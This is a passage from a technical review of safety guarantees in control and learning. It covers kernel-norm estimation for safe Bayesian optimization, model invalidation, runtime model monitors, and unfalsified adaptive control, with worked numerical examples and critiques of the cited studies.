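Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the slope limit and the noise bound are also unknown, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that data can't supply the slope limit, because the queries needed to estimate it would already have to be safe. They argue for LoSBO on the grounds that a slope limit has a clear meaning for practitioners. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization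 and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving the limit from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations, and *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) requires a slope limit and a noise bound for each safety constraint. Using a slope limit instead of a kernel norm seems a real improvement, since an engineer may know how strongly a motor can respond to a change in its settings but will rarely have a view on a kernel norm. However, a slope limit from a simulator is valid only if the real machine responds no more sharply than the simulated one.

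### Estimating the norm from random functions

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm in the certificate but estimate it from data. After each reading, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings so far. Each function is a weighted sum of about 500 kernel bumps, some centred at the measured inputs and the rest at random positions. The algorithm gives the randomly placed bumps random weights between −1 and 1, then chooses the other weights so that the function matches the readings. It discards the functions with the largest norms (about 78 of them with the paper's settings) and takes the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network can raise this estimate, but the proof doesn't depend on the network.

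The guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Under this assumption, we can be 99% confident that the estimate has at least a 90% probability of being high enough. The guarantee allows another 1% chance of failure due to noise, so the probability that all queries are safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. This permits an unsafe query in almost 11% of runs, compared with 1% for SafeOpt when the engineer knows a valid norm bound.

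In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm of only two. In another test, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt queried unsafe inputs with an assumed norm of 1. With an assumed norm of 25, it stayed safe but missed the maximum. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the maximum. It also stayed safe in six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander in wind, and through 30 iterations on a real pendulum.

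The 200 test functions were themselves sums of randomly placed bumps with random weights, so the test is weak evidence about functions of other kinds. The estimate also depends heavily on the settings of the random functions. With 500 independent weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the squared norm averages 500/3, so the norm is about 13. If the engineer drew the weights between −0.1 and 0.1, the norm would be about 1.3. Readings reduce the influence of this choice, but only near the inputs where they were taken. If the true norm is 50 because of a sharp drop that no reading has reached, functions built with weights between −1 and 1 will almost never have a norm that high.

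Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption implies a "sampling oracle" and that the random functions impose a prior on the true one. The method thus replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a distribution of functions. The advantage of the new guess is that data can modify its consequences, but data can't show that the true function is a typical draw.

One step of their proof also looks doubtful. It sets B to the smaller of the new estimate and the previous one, so B can only fall as readings arrive, and it assumes the result is at least as reliable as each estimate alone. But if two estimates each have a 10% chance of being too low, the smaller one can have up to a 20% chance of being too low. B also cannot rise when later readings indicate a higher norm.

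Safe exploration makes any such estimate harder, because the algorithm may not sample where the function is likely to be roughest. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a factor *a* at every step. The state decays slowly at *a* = 0.9999 and grows without bound at *a* = 1.0001, so performance changes drastically at the edge of the safe region. They therefore estimate separate norms for small cubes around the readings. This lets the algorithm explore faster where the function is smooth, but each cube then needs its own version of the assumption.

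### Extrapolating the norm

In May 2026, Wenzel and colleagues proposed a method that uses no random functions. The smallest norm that fits a set of exact readings rises towards the true norm as the readings become denser. Wenzel and colleagues proved that if the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel's space requires, the part of it that the fit still misses shrinks, in norm, like a power of the spacing h between readings. Their first algorithm fits the curve

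*‖s‖² ≈ c − c′·hᵇ*

to the squared norms from a series of finer and finer grids, and takes √c, the value that the curve reaches at h = 0, as the norm. A second algorithm aims for an upper bound. It measures how much the fit changes from one grid to the next and adds up all the changes still to come as a geometric series.

They tested both algorithms on functions of one variable whose norms they could calculate exactly, with up to 513 readings. The first algorithm came within about 0.1% of the true norm and the second within about 0.5%. They write that the second always gave an upper bound, but their table contains an exception. For sin(2πx) under the first Matérn kernel, it gave 4.49873, which is below the true norm of 4.49880. The difference is negligible in practice, but it shows that the "upper bound" is an estimate.

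Wenzel and colleagues also applied the method to a controller for a chemical reactor. Computing this controller's commands exactly means solving an optimisation problem at every step, so engineers would like to replace the controller with a fast approximation whose error they can bound. The first algorithm estimated the controller's norm at 45.96. Wenzel and colleagues then fitted an approximation to 50 random points and found that the error bound held at every point on a 100 by 100 grid.

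The method requires exact readings at any inputs the engineer chooses, including unsafe ones. This is realistic for a controller that exists as a computer program, but not for a machine with settings that are too dangerous to try. The method also needs a dense grid of inputs, which limits it to functions of a few variables.

Even where exact readings are available, the extrapolation assumes that the function has no features finer than the grid. Suppose we add to sin(2πx) a narrow triangular spike of height 0.3 that fits exactly between two neighbouring points of an even 513-point grid. The function still has the extra smoothness that the theorem requires, and none of the readings change, so the first algorithm still estimates the norm at 4.50, although the true norm is now 8.1. At the tip of the spike, an error bound based on 4.50 allows an error of at most 0.2, but the actual error is 0.3.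 Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that with finitely many points their algorithms are "to some extent heuristic", and compare them to using the normal distribution for a finite sample. The untested premise is now that the grid is fine enough for the theorem's limiting behaviour to have set in. An engineer can check this premise further by refining the grid, a check that isn't available for a guessed norm on a physical machine, but a narrower spike could still fit between the points of the finer grid.

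### The assumption in current work

Recent algorithms still assume that the norm is known. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) lets engineers describe noise in several ways, including from data, but assumes a known kernel norm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to control a system. Its algorithm draws many random models of the system and accepts a control policy only if the policy's expected cost stays below a limit in all of them. Here, B limits the norm of the difference between the true system and the engineer's initial model of it, such as a simulator.

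A cautious guess is even more of a drawback here than in SafeOpt, because the number of random models that the safety theorem requires grows exponentially with B². For a system with two state variables, raising B from 3 to 4 multiplies this number by about 1,100. Vignola and colleagues observe that far fewer models are enough in practice, and in their experiments with Gaussian processes the algorithm stayed within its cost limit throughout training. For a real remote-controlled car, they replaced the Gaussian processes with a set of neural networks, to which the theorem does not apply. The evidence for the car's safety is therefore the record of its runs, in which it also stayed within its limit.

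## Model classes: ruling out models before and during operation

Engineers who design controllers usually know more about a machine than slope limits or kernel norms can express, because they have equations for how it should respond, even if the equations are slightly wrong. Their guarantees assume that the real machine belongs to a class of models built around those equations. Engineers can test this assumption against data before the machine goes into service. They can also use data collected while the machine runs to rule out individual models, which may let the controller act less cautiously.

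### A nominal model and a bounded error

In robust control, engineers design a controller that works for every system close enough to a nominal model, which is their best set of equations. If u is the input and y the measured output, the premise is

*y = Pu + Δu + w.*

P is the nominal model, w is noise of at most ε, and Δ is the unmodelled part, an unknown system that reacts to the same input as P. The gain of Δ is at most γ, which means that up to any moment, the sum of its squared outputs is at most γ² times the sum of its squared inputs.

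In 1989 Roy Smith and John Doyle asked how an experiment could contradict such a premise, a problem now known as model invalidation. The engineer subtracts the nominal prediction from the record, then asks whether any permitted noise and any permitted unmodelled part add up to the remainder. If none do, the data falsify the premises. Smith and Doyle worked with measurements at individual frequencies, and in 1992 Kameshwar Poolla and colleagues gave a test for ordinary records over time. If the unmodelled part may itself change over time, the test looks for noise values wₜ of at most ε such that the remainder e = y − Pu − w satisfies

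*e₀² + … + e_k² ≤ γ²·(u₀² + … + u_k²) for every k.*

Suppose the nominal model is y = 2u and the input is 1 followed by 0. The model predicts 2 and 0, but the readings are 2.3 and 0.4. If the readings are exact, the unmodelled part needs a gain of at least √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If the noise can reach 0.1, it may account for part of each mismatch, and a gain of 0.36 is enough. A guarantee that tolerates a gain of up to 0.45 is therefore consistent with the data if the noise can reach 0.1, but not if the readings are exact. With an input ten times larger, the noise bound would matter much less, because the effect of the unmodelled part grows with the input and the noise does not. Mismatches of 3 and 4 would then require a gain of at least 0.49 even with noise of 0.1.

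If the engineer also assumes that the unmodelled part never changes, exact readings of 2.3 and 0.4 imply a gain of at least 0.56 instead of 0.5. A fixed system would respond to every pulse with 0.3 and then 0.4, and the responses to successive pulses could add together. The extra assumption makes the premise easier to falsify. The result is always a lower limit, and it applies only to the inputs in the record. If the unmodelled part is a fast vibration that slow inputs don't excite, even a long record of slow movements will barely test its gain.

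### Comparing a new record with old ones

Model invalidation does not require a nominal model. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) starts from a slope limit, noise bounds and noisy records of earlier runs. The algorithm builds an upper and a lower curve from the old readings, like those in the pairwise slope test. The curves have to be further apart than in that test because the readings of the system's current state are also noisy. The algorithm then takes a new record and looks for true outputs and disturbances that reproduce it while staying between the curves. If there are none, and the slope limit and noise bounds hold, the new record cannot have come from the system that produced the old ones.

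For example, suppose each output depends only on the previous one, the slope limit is 0.5, each reading is wrong by at most 0.1, and nothing else disturbs the system. In an earlier run, a reading of 0 followed a reading of 0. In the new run, the first reading is 1, so the true value is at most 1.1. The upper curve limits the next true value to 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.15 = 0.7. The 0.15 allows for noise in the old readings. The next reading can therefore be at most 0.8. A reading of 0.9 would show that the system has changed or that one of the other premises is false.

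Leaving out some old readings to save computing time moves the curves apart, which causes no false alarms but makes the check weaker. If the slope limit is unknown, Jin and colleagues estimate it from the data. An estimate that is too low brings the curves too close together, and the test may then reject a record from the right system.

### Acting safely under every surviving model

An engineer with several candidate models can design one controller for all of them. The controller takes only actions that are safe under every model the data have not yet ruled out. Ruling out a model removes its restrictions on the controller, much as shrinking a parameter set allowed a narrower path between obstacles.

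In *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*, Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2018) applied this to a computer that adjusts a patient's infusion of propofol, a drug that causes unconsciousness but also lowers blood pressure. They required that blood pressure never fall more than 50% below its starting value. Nobody knows beforehand how strongly a new patient will react, so they used models of ten at-risk patients and assumed the new patient matches one of them.

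Each model has a set of states from which some permitted infusion could keep the patient within the safety limits. The safety system keeps the patient in the states common to all these sets, so a single very sensitive model restricts the dose for every patient. At each measurement, the system discards any model whose predicted blood pressure differs from the measured one by more than 17%. In recordings from two real patients, the first few minutes of data were enough to discard the outlying models.

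They then simulated nine patients with three versions of the safety system. The controller aimed for an index of 50 on a scale of unconsciousness where the recommended range is 40 to 60:

| Safety system | Blood pressure | Anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|
| knows the patient's own model | within the limit | every patient reached the recommended range |
| safe under all the models | within the limit | most patients never became unconscious enough |
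| discards falsified models | within the limit | every patient reached the recommended range |

Discarding models thus removed almost all the disadvantage of not knowing the patient. It also works well with missing data, because a gap in the record rules out no models and leaves the system as cautious as before.

The safety result shows much less. The simulated patients came from the model set, and the 17% was the largest error the models had made on the ten patients they were fitted to, so the rule could not discard any simulated patient's own model. Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge that a real patient may not match any model in the set. Their proof also treats the 17% as measurement noise, but an error between a fitted model and real data usually comes partly from the model. The safety system limits the largest fall in blood pressure that any remaining model predicts, and uses the measured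 pressure only to discard models. If part of the 17% is model error, a patient's real blood pressure could fall by more than 50% while every remaining model predicts a smaller fall.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) applies the same principle to reinforcement learning. Before the learning program runs, engineers prepare a set of models, each with its own control rules and a computer-checked proof that the rules are safe if the model is right. Automatic procedures create new models from old ones and adapt the proofs. One procedure replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle, and changes the controller to stay clear of the whole circle. While the program runs, it chooses only actions that are safe under all remaining models, and drops any model that is inconsistent with what it observes.

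An active version prefers actions that will distinguish between models, as long as those actions are safe under all the models. If, in every state, each wrong model can be ruled out by such an action, the chance that a wrong model remains tends to zero. Fulton and Platzer also prove that the program never drops the accurate model and never enters an unsafe state if the initial set included the accurate model and there is always an action that is safe under every remaining model.

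They tested the method on a simulated cruise control that follows another car, where the strength of the response to its commands is unknown. It had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method that relied on a single model, and it earned more reward. In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection and then avoided a pedestrian. The program restored the full set of models between tasks, because a model that was wrong at the intersection might be right at the crosswalk. As in the anaesthesia study, the set of models was meant to contain the right one, so the experiments confirm the theorem but don't test its main premise.

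### A true system outside the set

Suppose a car has three candidate models, in which full braking slows it by 5, 4 or 2.5 metres per second each second. Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 40, 50 or 80 metres, so a controller that must be safe under all three models keeps at least 80 metres from a stationary obstacle at that speed. The real brakes achieve 3.5, which is not in the set, and stop the car in 57 metres. The controller is still safe because braking in the weakest model happens to be weaker than the car's real braking.

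Now the car brakes for one second to find out which model is right. Each speed reading can be wrong by 0.3 m/s, so a measured change in speed can be wrong by up to 0.6 m/s. The car slows by 3.5 m/s, which is 1.5 less than the first model predicts, 0.5 less than the second and 1 more than the third. The controller therefore drops the first and third models, keeps the second, and reduces its distance to 50 metres, which is 7 metres too short. The third model was false, so discarding it was correct, but the longer distance it required had kept the car safe even though the true model was not in the set.

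With a tighter tolerance, the test would have falsified all three models. Fulton and Platzer's published algorithm, like many designs that use parameter sets, has no step for this case. It permits every action that is safe under all remaining models. If no models remain, every action meets this condition, so the algorithm as written lifts all restrictions just when the data have shown that its guarantee rests on a false premise. A programmer can easily prevent this by treating an empty set of models as an alarm.

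### Turning a proof into a runtime check

Fulton and Platzer use ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, to help decide which models to drop. ModelPlex derives runtime checks from safety proofs. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses such checks because a proof can't show whether its model is realistic.

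The method begins with a program that describes both the controller and the physics. Take a car with speed v at a distance d from a stationary obstacle. Once a second, the controller chooses an acceleration a. It may always brake fully, with a = −4. It may choose any value from −4 to 2 only if

*d ≥ v + 1 + (v + 2)²/8.*

The right-hand side is the distance the car covers in one second of full acceleration (v + 1) plus the distance it then needs to stop. This is a simple case of the safe following distance that Strauss and Mitsch (2023) verify in *Slow Down, Move Over*.

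The next step is to prove the model safe using an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, remains true after every cycle and rules out a collision. Here the invariant is d ≥ v²/8, which means the car can still stop in time.

ModelPlex then asks what measurements would show that the real car has stayed within the model. If d and v are the old measurements and d⁺ and v⁺ the new ones, the question is whether some run of the model leads from the old values to the new. A theorem prover turns this into plain arithmetic, replacing each choice in the program with an "or" and each equation of motion with its solution. For one full second in which the car keeps moving, the result is:

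*Either a = −4, or a is between −4 and 2 and d ≥ v + 1 + (v + 2)²/8. Also, v⁺ = v + a and d⁺ = d − v − a/2.*

The car's computer puts its measurements into the formula after every cycle. If the formula is true, the model allows the step the car just took, so the invariant still holds and the proof still covers the car. The check needs only a few additions and comparisons because all the difficult reasoning happened beforehand. When the equations of motion have no simple solution, the formula can check the conditions that the proof used instead of the exact path, which also makes it less likely to fail on harmless deviations.

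The first sentence of the formula concerns the controller, and the computer can check it before a command reaches the engine. At 18 m/s and 60 metres, a command to accelerate fails because the formula requires 69 metres. A fallback controller then replaces the command with full braking, which is useful if the command came from a neural network or other unverified software. The second sentence concerns the physics, and the computer can check it only after the car has moved.

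### Sensor errors and slow drift

Real measurements never match such equations exactly. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) therefore check whether any possible true values within sensor error of the readings would satisfy the model. This applies the earlier test for unfalsified premises to one step at a time. Similarly, they allow the real effect of an engine or brake command to differ from the intended effect by a fixed amount.

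A check on two consecutive readings can miss a slow drift. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft, which the model assumes is constant. The true speed is 0.5 and the sensor error is at most 0.1, so two valid readings can differ by up to 0.2. When the speed begins to drift, the check accepts two changed readings in a row and raises an alarm only at the third, after a larger jump. Over n steps, such a check can accept a total deviation of 2(n + 1) times the sensor error. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a step that passes the check is still safe, but only if the controller keeps enough margin for every true value that each new reading allows. They note that this margin can inhibit motion.

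After each reading, their improved check narrows the range of possible true values and carries that range forward as a summary of the readings so far. In the braking example, the car's true speed falls from 20 to 16.5 and then 13 m/s, while the model that assumes braking at 4 m/s² predicts 16 and then 12. Each one-second change differs from the prediction by 0.5 m/s, within the tolerance of 0.6, so the simple check accepts both. The improved check compares the full fall of 7 m/s with the predicted 8 and raises an alarm after two seconds.

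Simulations give some idea of how often the simple check misses a violation. Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for several systems and injected random disturbances. The monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect, but with sensor errors, about 6% of the steps that passed the water tank monitor should have raised an alarm. All of these checks also assume that no sensor error exceeds its limit. A faulty sensor whose readings fit the model raises no alarm.

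### What the fallback assumes

Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about fallback control. The one about bad commands shows that the invariant still holds if the monitor stops a command before it takes effect and the fallback issues a permitted one, as long as the physics follows the model.

The theorem gives a weaker guarantee when the physics itself departs from the model. It assumes that the fallback starts from the last state that agreed with the model, but the monitor can only detect the violation in the next state. The theorem therefore shows only that the system would recover "if the fallback were to interfere at the start of the violation". It also assumes that the machine obeys the model once the fallback takes over, even though the machine has just violated the model.

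Suppose the car with weak brakes is travelling at 18 m/s, 69 metres from the obstacle. The rule only just permits full acceleration, and one second later the car is doing 20 m/s with 50 metres left, exactly the distance it needs to stop according to the model. It brakes fully, but slows by only 3.5 m/s each second. Even with perfect sensors, the first alarm comes after one second of braking, when the car has about 32 metres left and needs 39 to stop. With the sensor errors above, the check with memory raises its alarm after two seconds of braking, when the car has 17 metres left and needs 24, and the simple check never raises one. In all three cases the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, because the fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing.

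The alarm was useless because the car got its first evidence about the brakes after it had used up the margin that depended on them. Two seconds of braking on an empty road would have falsified the same model at no risk. Another remedy is to prove safety under a weaker assumption. If the model had allowed braking to be up to 0.5 m/s² below the commanded 4 m/s², the car would have kept a gap of at least 57 metres at 20 m/s.

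A fallback may also depend on other people's behaviour. In the traffic rules that Strauss and Mitsch formalise, a car that is too close to the one in front must brake at a set minimum rate. The proof assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than a stated maximum. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car reacts within one second, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less, a gap of 56.5 metres is enough. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the required gap is 61.5 metres, and a rear car that kept only 56.5 metres may hit it despite having followed every rule.

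Even stopping is not always safe. Mitsch and colleagues prove "passive safety" for a robot among moving obstacles, meaning the robot is never moving when a collision happens. Such a robot may still stop where an approaching vehicle can't avoid it. They also prove a stronger property, that the robot leaves other vehicles enough room to stop. This second proof needs assumptions about how well those vehicles brake and how quickly they react.

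### Combining uncertain monitors

Some assumptions can't be checked with certainty during operation. For example, a proof may hold only for certain starting positions, while the sensors show only roughly where the machine started. A monitor can then estimate the probability that the assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) studies how to combine several such estimates into one.

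Their procedure first verifies the system under explicit assumptions and records which combination of them is enough for safety. It then builds and calibrates a monitor for each assumption. A monitor is well calibrated if, for example, the assumption holds on about 80% of the occasions when the monitor's output is 0.8. Finally, a formula combines the monitors' outputs.

If safety requires two assumptions to hold and their monitors output probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest formula multiplies them to get 0.72. This is right if the assumptions are independent. Otherwise the probability that both hold could be anything from 0.7 to 0.8. Dependence matters more when safety requires only one of two sensors to work. If each works with probability 0.9, the probability that at least one works is 0.99 if they are independent, but only 0.9 if they always fail together. Ruchkin and colleagues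 warn about assumptions that share a cause of failure, and leave other kinds of dependence to future work.

Multiplying the monitors' outputs can also give an overconfident estimate when each monitor is perfectly calibrated. If the product is 0.5, each output must have been at least 0.5, but the product alone doesn't show how much higher either was. Their theorem therefore guarantees only that both assumptions hold with probability at least 0.25. They suggest squaring the product as a more cautious alternative.

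They tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. One was a weak car that had to climb a hill in time, on slopes that were sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and one of its fins jammed in about a third of the runs. A common measure of such predictions is how often a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. On this measure, the product scored 78% for the car, against 70% and 67% for the separate monitors, and 82% for the underwater vehicle, against 80% and 66%.

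These improvements are useful but fall far short of what a safety guarantee would need. In the worst range of outputs, the product overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points on average in both systems. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using confidence monitors as an early warning rather than a final judgement. Calibration also requires examples in which each assumption is known to have held or failed, and those examples must resemble the conditions in which the system will operate.

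According to one of their theorems, the probability that a system is safe after its assumptions have failed is at most e₁ + e₂. Here e₁ limits the chance that behaviour outside the model is safe, and e₂ limits the chance that behaviour the model covers but the assumptions exclude is safe. If e₁ is 0.05 and e₂ is 0.1, a system whose assumptions have failed is safe at most 15% of the time, and possibly never. The theorem therefore does not guarantee safety when an assumption is false. When e₁ + e₂ is small, an alarm is worth heeding because a failed assumption usually means the system is unsafe. In the experiments, 18% of the car's cases and 6% of the underwater vehicle's were safe although the assumptions had failed.

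For the dial whose margin was 1 + 2|x|, the slope premise was false but every setting was safe, so e₂ would be 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. To check whether e₁ and e₂ are small, an engineer needs many runs in which the assumptions fail. A simulator can supply them, but only for the kinds of failure its programmers thought to include.

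## Unfalsified control: testing controllers instead of models

A robust controller's guarantee assumes a limit on the gap between the nominal model and the real machine. Data can falsify this assumption but never confirm it. In *The unfalsified control concept and learning*, Safonov and Tsao (1997) therefore proposed testing the controller directly, without a model. An engineer lists candidate controllers and discards any that the recorded data already show cannot meet the specification, possibly without ever having connected them to the machine. Safonov and Tsao presented this as a complement to robust control, which can still supply the candidates.

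In unfalsified control, the data falsify a controller if they imply that it would violate the specification if it were in charge. Otherwise the controller is unfalsified. The set of unfalsified controllers shrinks as data arrive, like the feasible set of models.

### The command that would have produced the record

The deduction relies on a reconstructed command. Let r be the command (or "reference") that the machine's output y should follow, and let u be the input that the controller sends to the machine. The simplest controller multiplies the tracking error by a fixed gain C, so that u = C(r − y). Solving for r gives

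*r̃ = y + u/C.*

The fictitious reference signal of a candidate controller C is the command that would have produced exactly the recorded u and y if C had been controlling the system.

Suppose an engineer runs a machine from rest with a gain of 1 and a constant command of 2, and records three steps:

| Step | Input u | Output y | Fictitious command for C = 0.5 | Fictitious command for C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
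| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

The specification requires that, for every command, the squared tracking errors over the first three steps add up to at most half the sum of the squared commands. The gain of 1 met this requirement in this run, since its squared errors added up to 5.25 and the limit was 6.

Given the commands 4, 3 and 2.5, the candidate gain of 0.5 would have sent the inputs 2, 1 and 0.5. These are the inputs the machine received in the real run, so it would have responded with the same outputs. The errors would have been 4, 2 and 1, whose squares add up to 21, which exceeds the limit of 15.6 for these commands. The data therefore falsify the gain of 0.5, even though nobody has tried it or written down an equation for the machine. This assumes that the machine, its starting state and any disturbances would have been the same as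 in the recorded run.

The candidate gain of 2 passes easily, with 1.3 against a limit of 3.2, and so does a gain of 5, with 0.2 against 2.1. But the record is also consistent with a machine that adds half of each input to its output. On that machine, with a gain of 5 and a constant command of 1, the output would go from 0 to 2.5, −1.25 and 4.4, swinging ever more widely. The gain of 5 still passes because the record tests each candidate on only one command, and this one happens to be a command it would have followed well.

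This specification favours high gains for any machine, because the fictitious error r̃ − y equals u/C, which shrinks as the gain rises since u is already recorded. *Controller Parameter Adaptation Algorithm Using Unfalsified Control Theory and Gradient Method*, by Jun and Safonov, shows this effect in a simulation. Their algorithm adjusts a gain whenever the recent data falsify it. The gain climbed from 0.1 to about 177 when they limited the accumulated error, but stopped at 2.77 when they limited the current error instead. For the machine they simulated, a sudden change of command would make the output overshoot by about 79% with the higher gain and 9% with the lower one.

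### The theorem

Jun and Safonov restate the theorem that Safonov and Tsao proved for controllers in general. A controller K is unfalsified if and only if

*for every (r₀, y₀, u₀) that agrees with the record and with K, there is a pair (y₁, u₁) such that (r₀, y₁, u₁) agrees with the record, with K and with the specification.*

The signals y₁ and u₁ must match the measurements where they exist but are free elsewhere, especially in the future. So a controller remains unfalsified as long as some continuation of the record would let it meet the specification. If the record determines the past command uniquely, as it does for a simple gain, the test is to compute r̃ and check whether the specification holds for it. The theorem mostly restates the definition in terms of sets. The practical advance is the fictitious reference, which makes the definition computable.

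The test places no constraints on future behaviour, so Jun and Safonov accept that it cannot support claims about that behaviour, including stability. They also say there is no systematic way to choose the candidate controllers. The data may falsify every controller on a short list, but a longer list takes more computing time.

### An unexcited resonance

Van Helvoort, de Jager and Steinbuch (2005) tried the method on a physical machine in *Unfalsified Control Using an Ellipsoidal Unfalsified Region Applied to a Motion System*, and wrote that they knew of no earlier experiment. The machine was a motor that turns a load through a thin, flexible bar, and its controller had four adjustable parameters. After each measurement, the algorithm kept only the parameter values that would have held the output within a threshold of its target. This is set-membership identification applied to the controller's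 parameters instead of the machine's. The algorithm enclosed the remaining values in an ellipsoid and changed the controller only when the data falsified the current one.

Over 50 seconds, the threshold tightened from 2.05 to about 0.06 radians. The algorithm settled on a controller that followed a sine wave of one cycle per second to within the threshold. The group then checked this controller against a separate measurement of how the machine responds at each frequency. The loop was stable, but near 46 cycles per second, where the flexible bar resonates, its phase margin was only 15 degrees. An extra delay of about 0.9 milliseconds, less than one sampling period, would have made it unstable.

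Van Helvoort and colleagues explain that the slow sine wave did not excite the resonance, so the weakness produced no large tracking error. The engineers found the weakness by using the kind of information about the machine that unfalsified control is meant not to need.

### Switching to the lowest cost

Other versions of the method run continuously and switch among a fixed list of candidates. In the 1980s Bengt Mårtensson showed that an algorithm can stabilise a machine without any model of it by trying controllers in a set order until one works, but this can take a long time if the list is long. With fictitious references, an algorithm can rank all the candidates from the same data and switch directly to the best one.

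The ranking needs a cost for each candidate. A common choice is

*V(t) = the largest value, over all times τ up to t, of ( ‖u‖² + ‖r̃ − y‖² ) / ( ‖r̃‖² + α ).*

Here ‖u‖² is the integral of u² from the start to time τ, the other signals' norms are defined the same way, and α is a small positive constant. V is large if the candidate would have needed large inputs, or made large errors, in response to a small command. V can never fall because it is a running maximum.

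The switching rule comes from a 1992 paper by Stephen Morse, David Mayne and Graham Goodwin. The algorithm keeps the current controller until its cost exceeds the lowest cost on the list by more than a small margin ε, then switches to the candidate with the lowest cost. The margin prevents rapid switching between candidates with nearly equal costs.

This leads to a stable system only if the cost is linked to stability. A cost is cost-detectable for a list of candidates if, whenever the switching stops, the final controller's cost stays bounded exactly when the data do not falsify the system's stability. Stability here means that the accumulated size of u and y over time is at most a constant multiple of the accumulated size of the command, plus another constant to allow for the starting state.

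The switching stops if one candidate's cost never exceeds some bound B. When the algorithm adopts a controller, that controller has the lowest cost on the list, which is at most B. The lowest cost can't fall, so the controller's cost must rise by more than ε before the algorithm drops it. The algorithm can therefore adopt each controller at most B/ε + 1 times. After the last switch, the final controller's cost is bounded, and cost-detectability then implies stability.

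*Stability of Unfalsified Adaptive Control Using Multiple Controllers* (Wang and Safonov, 2005) proves that the system is stable if at least one controller on a finite list stabilises the machine. Their proof shows that after the last switch, the final controller's fictitious reference converges to the real command. They write that the theorem makes no assumptions about the machine, but it restricts the form of the candidate controllers, and for simplicity they set noise, disturbances and the initial state to zero.

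They were responding to a failure of methods that choose a controller by choosing a model. If none of the candidate models is close to the real machine, such a method can discard a stabilising controller and settle permanently on a destabilising one. Safonov (2016) adds in *Robust control* that this may continue even when any observer could see the instability. Wang and Safonov's theorem rules out that outcome if its remaining premise holds.

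### A good controller replaced by a bad one

In 2007 Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon, in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, tested the algorithm on a very simple machine. Its transfer function is 1/(s − 1), which means that its output y changes at the rate y + u, so without control any deviation grows exponentially. There are two candidates, with gains of 2 and 0.5. With a command r, the output changes at the rate

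- −y + 2r under the gain of 2, so deviations die away;
- 0.5y + 0.5r under the gain of 0.5, so deviations grow about twelvefold every five seconds.

The list therefore satisfies the premise of the theorem. The command is a sine wave, the machine starts at rest, and the algorithm starts with the good gain. It may switch only after a minimum interval, called the dwell time, which is initially 5 seconds. After 5 seconds, it replaces the good gain with the bad one. After another 5 seconds, it switches back and keeps the good gain for ever.

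The formula for V explains the mistake. Once the good gain has settled down, the signals are

*r = sin t, y = sin t − cos t, u = 2 cos t.*

The good gain's fictitious reference is the real command, sin t, and its error is cos t. The mean squares are 2 for the input, 0.5 for the error and 0.5 for the reference, so the cost ratio is (2 + 0.5)/0.5 = 5. The bad gain's fictitious reference is y + 2u = sin t + 3 cos t, and its error is 4 cos t. The input's mean square is still 2, but the error's is 8 and the reference's is 5, so the cost ratio is (2 + 8)/5 = 2. The bad gain looks better because its numerator is four times as large as the good gain's, while its denominator is ten times as large.

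A shorter dwell time doesn't reliably help. With a dwell time of 1 second, the algorithm uses the bad gain from 1 to 2 seconds and from 3 to 9 seconds, or 7 seconds in total. With a dwell time of 0.1 seconds, it uses the bad gain for 2.5 seconds but switches six times, and with 0.001 seconds it switches ten times.

The initial state matters much more. With the dwell time back at 5 seconds, Dehghani and colleagues report these results:

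| Initial state | Time under the bad gain | Largest control signal in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 s | 4.05 |
| 2 | 10 s | 54.65 |
| 5 | 15 s | 645 |
| 10 | 20 s | 7,483 |
| 120 | 35 s | 1,228,000 |

The running maximum causes much of this. A machine that starts at 10 needs a large input at once, when the sine wave has barely begun. The good gain's cost formula divides that large input by a tiny command, and for any α up to 1 the result exceeds 100. The cost can never come down, even though the good gain brings the machine under control within a few seconds. The bad gain's cost avoids this early peak because its fictitious command is large over the same period. The algorithm won't return to the good gain until the bad gain's cost exceeds the good gain's peak, which takes a very large deviation.

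For any fixed dwell time and any limit on the initial state, the bad gain can stay in use for only a limited time. No single time limit covers every initial state, and an engineer who knows nothing about the machine may not know how far from rest it will start.

### Instability that the cost does not show

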